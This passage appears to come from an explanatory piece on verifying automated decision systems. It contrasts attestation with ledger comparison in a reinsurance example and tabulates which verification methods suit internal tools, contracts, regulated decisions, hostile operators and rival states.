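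The danger for the reinsurer is that it replaces a better check with attestation. Suppose the insurer has ten faults a year, of which three are wrong policy versions and seven are bad rules or payments that bypass the layer. A monthly comparison of claims with the bank's ledger finds six of the ten. Attestation finds all three wrong versions but none of the others. If the reinsurer replaces the comparison with attestation, it gets more precise evidence but misses seven faults instead of four. It should pay for the ledger comparison first, and every certificate should list what the verifier didn't examine.

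### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on who might deceive whom.

| Situation | Main danger | Least costly adequate method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool, such as an agent that drafts staff memos | An honest mistake | An automatic comparison of the live settings with the approved file, and a few test requests | The company bears its own losses, and an outside verifier would add cost and another possible outage |
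| Contract between companies, such as the insurer and the reinsurer | A lapse, or a quiet increase in the limit | A policy hash in each decision, regular log summaries to the reinsurer, and random comparison with the bank's ledger; hardware attestation if the sums are large | The bank's records don't depend on the insurer, and the summaries expose later rewriting |
| Regulated decision, such as a loan refusal | An unfair rule, or a record that changes after a complaint | Commitments with random values, log summaries to the regulator, and confidential inspection by an auditor whom the company didn't choose | The commitments fix which rule applied, but a person has to judge whether it was fair |
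| Hostile operator | Deliberate misstatement | Hardware attestation on machines in someone else's custody, a list of approved chips, and outside records such as a ledger | The operator can falsify its own reports, and with physical access it may be able to extract a chip's key |
| Rival states | Cheating by one side, or spying by the other | Jointly designed devices, physical inspection and separately built verifiers that answer only agreed questions | Neither state will rely on the other's chips, clouds or auditors, and the stakes justify the expense |
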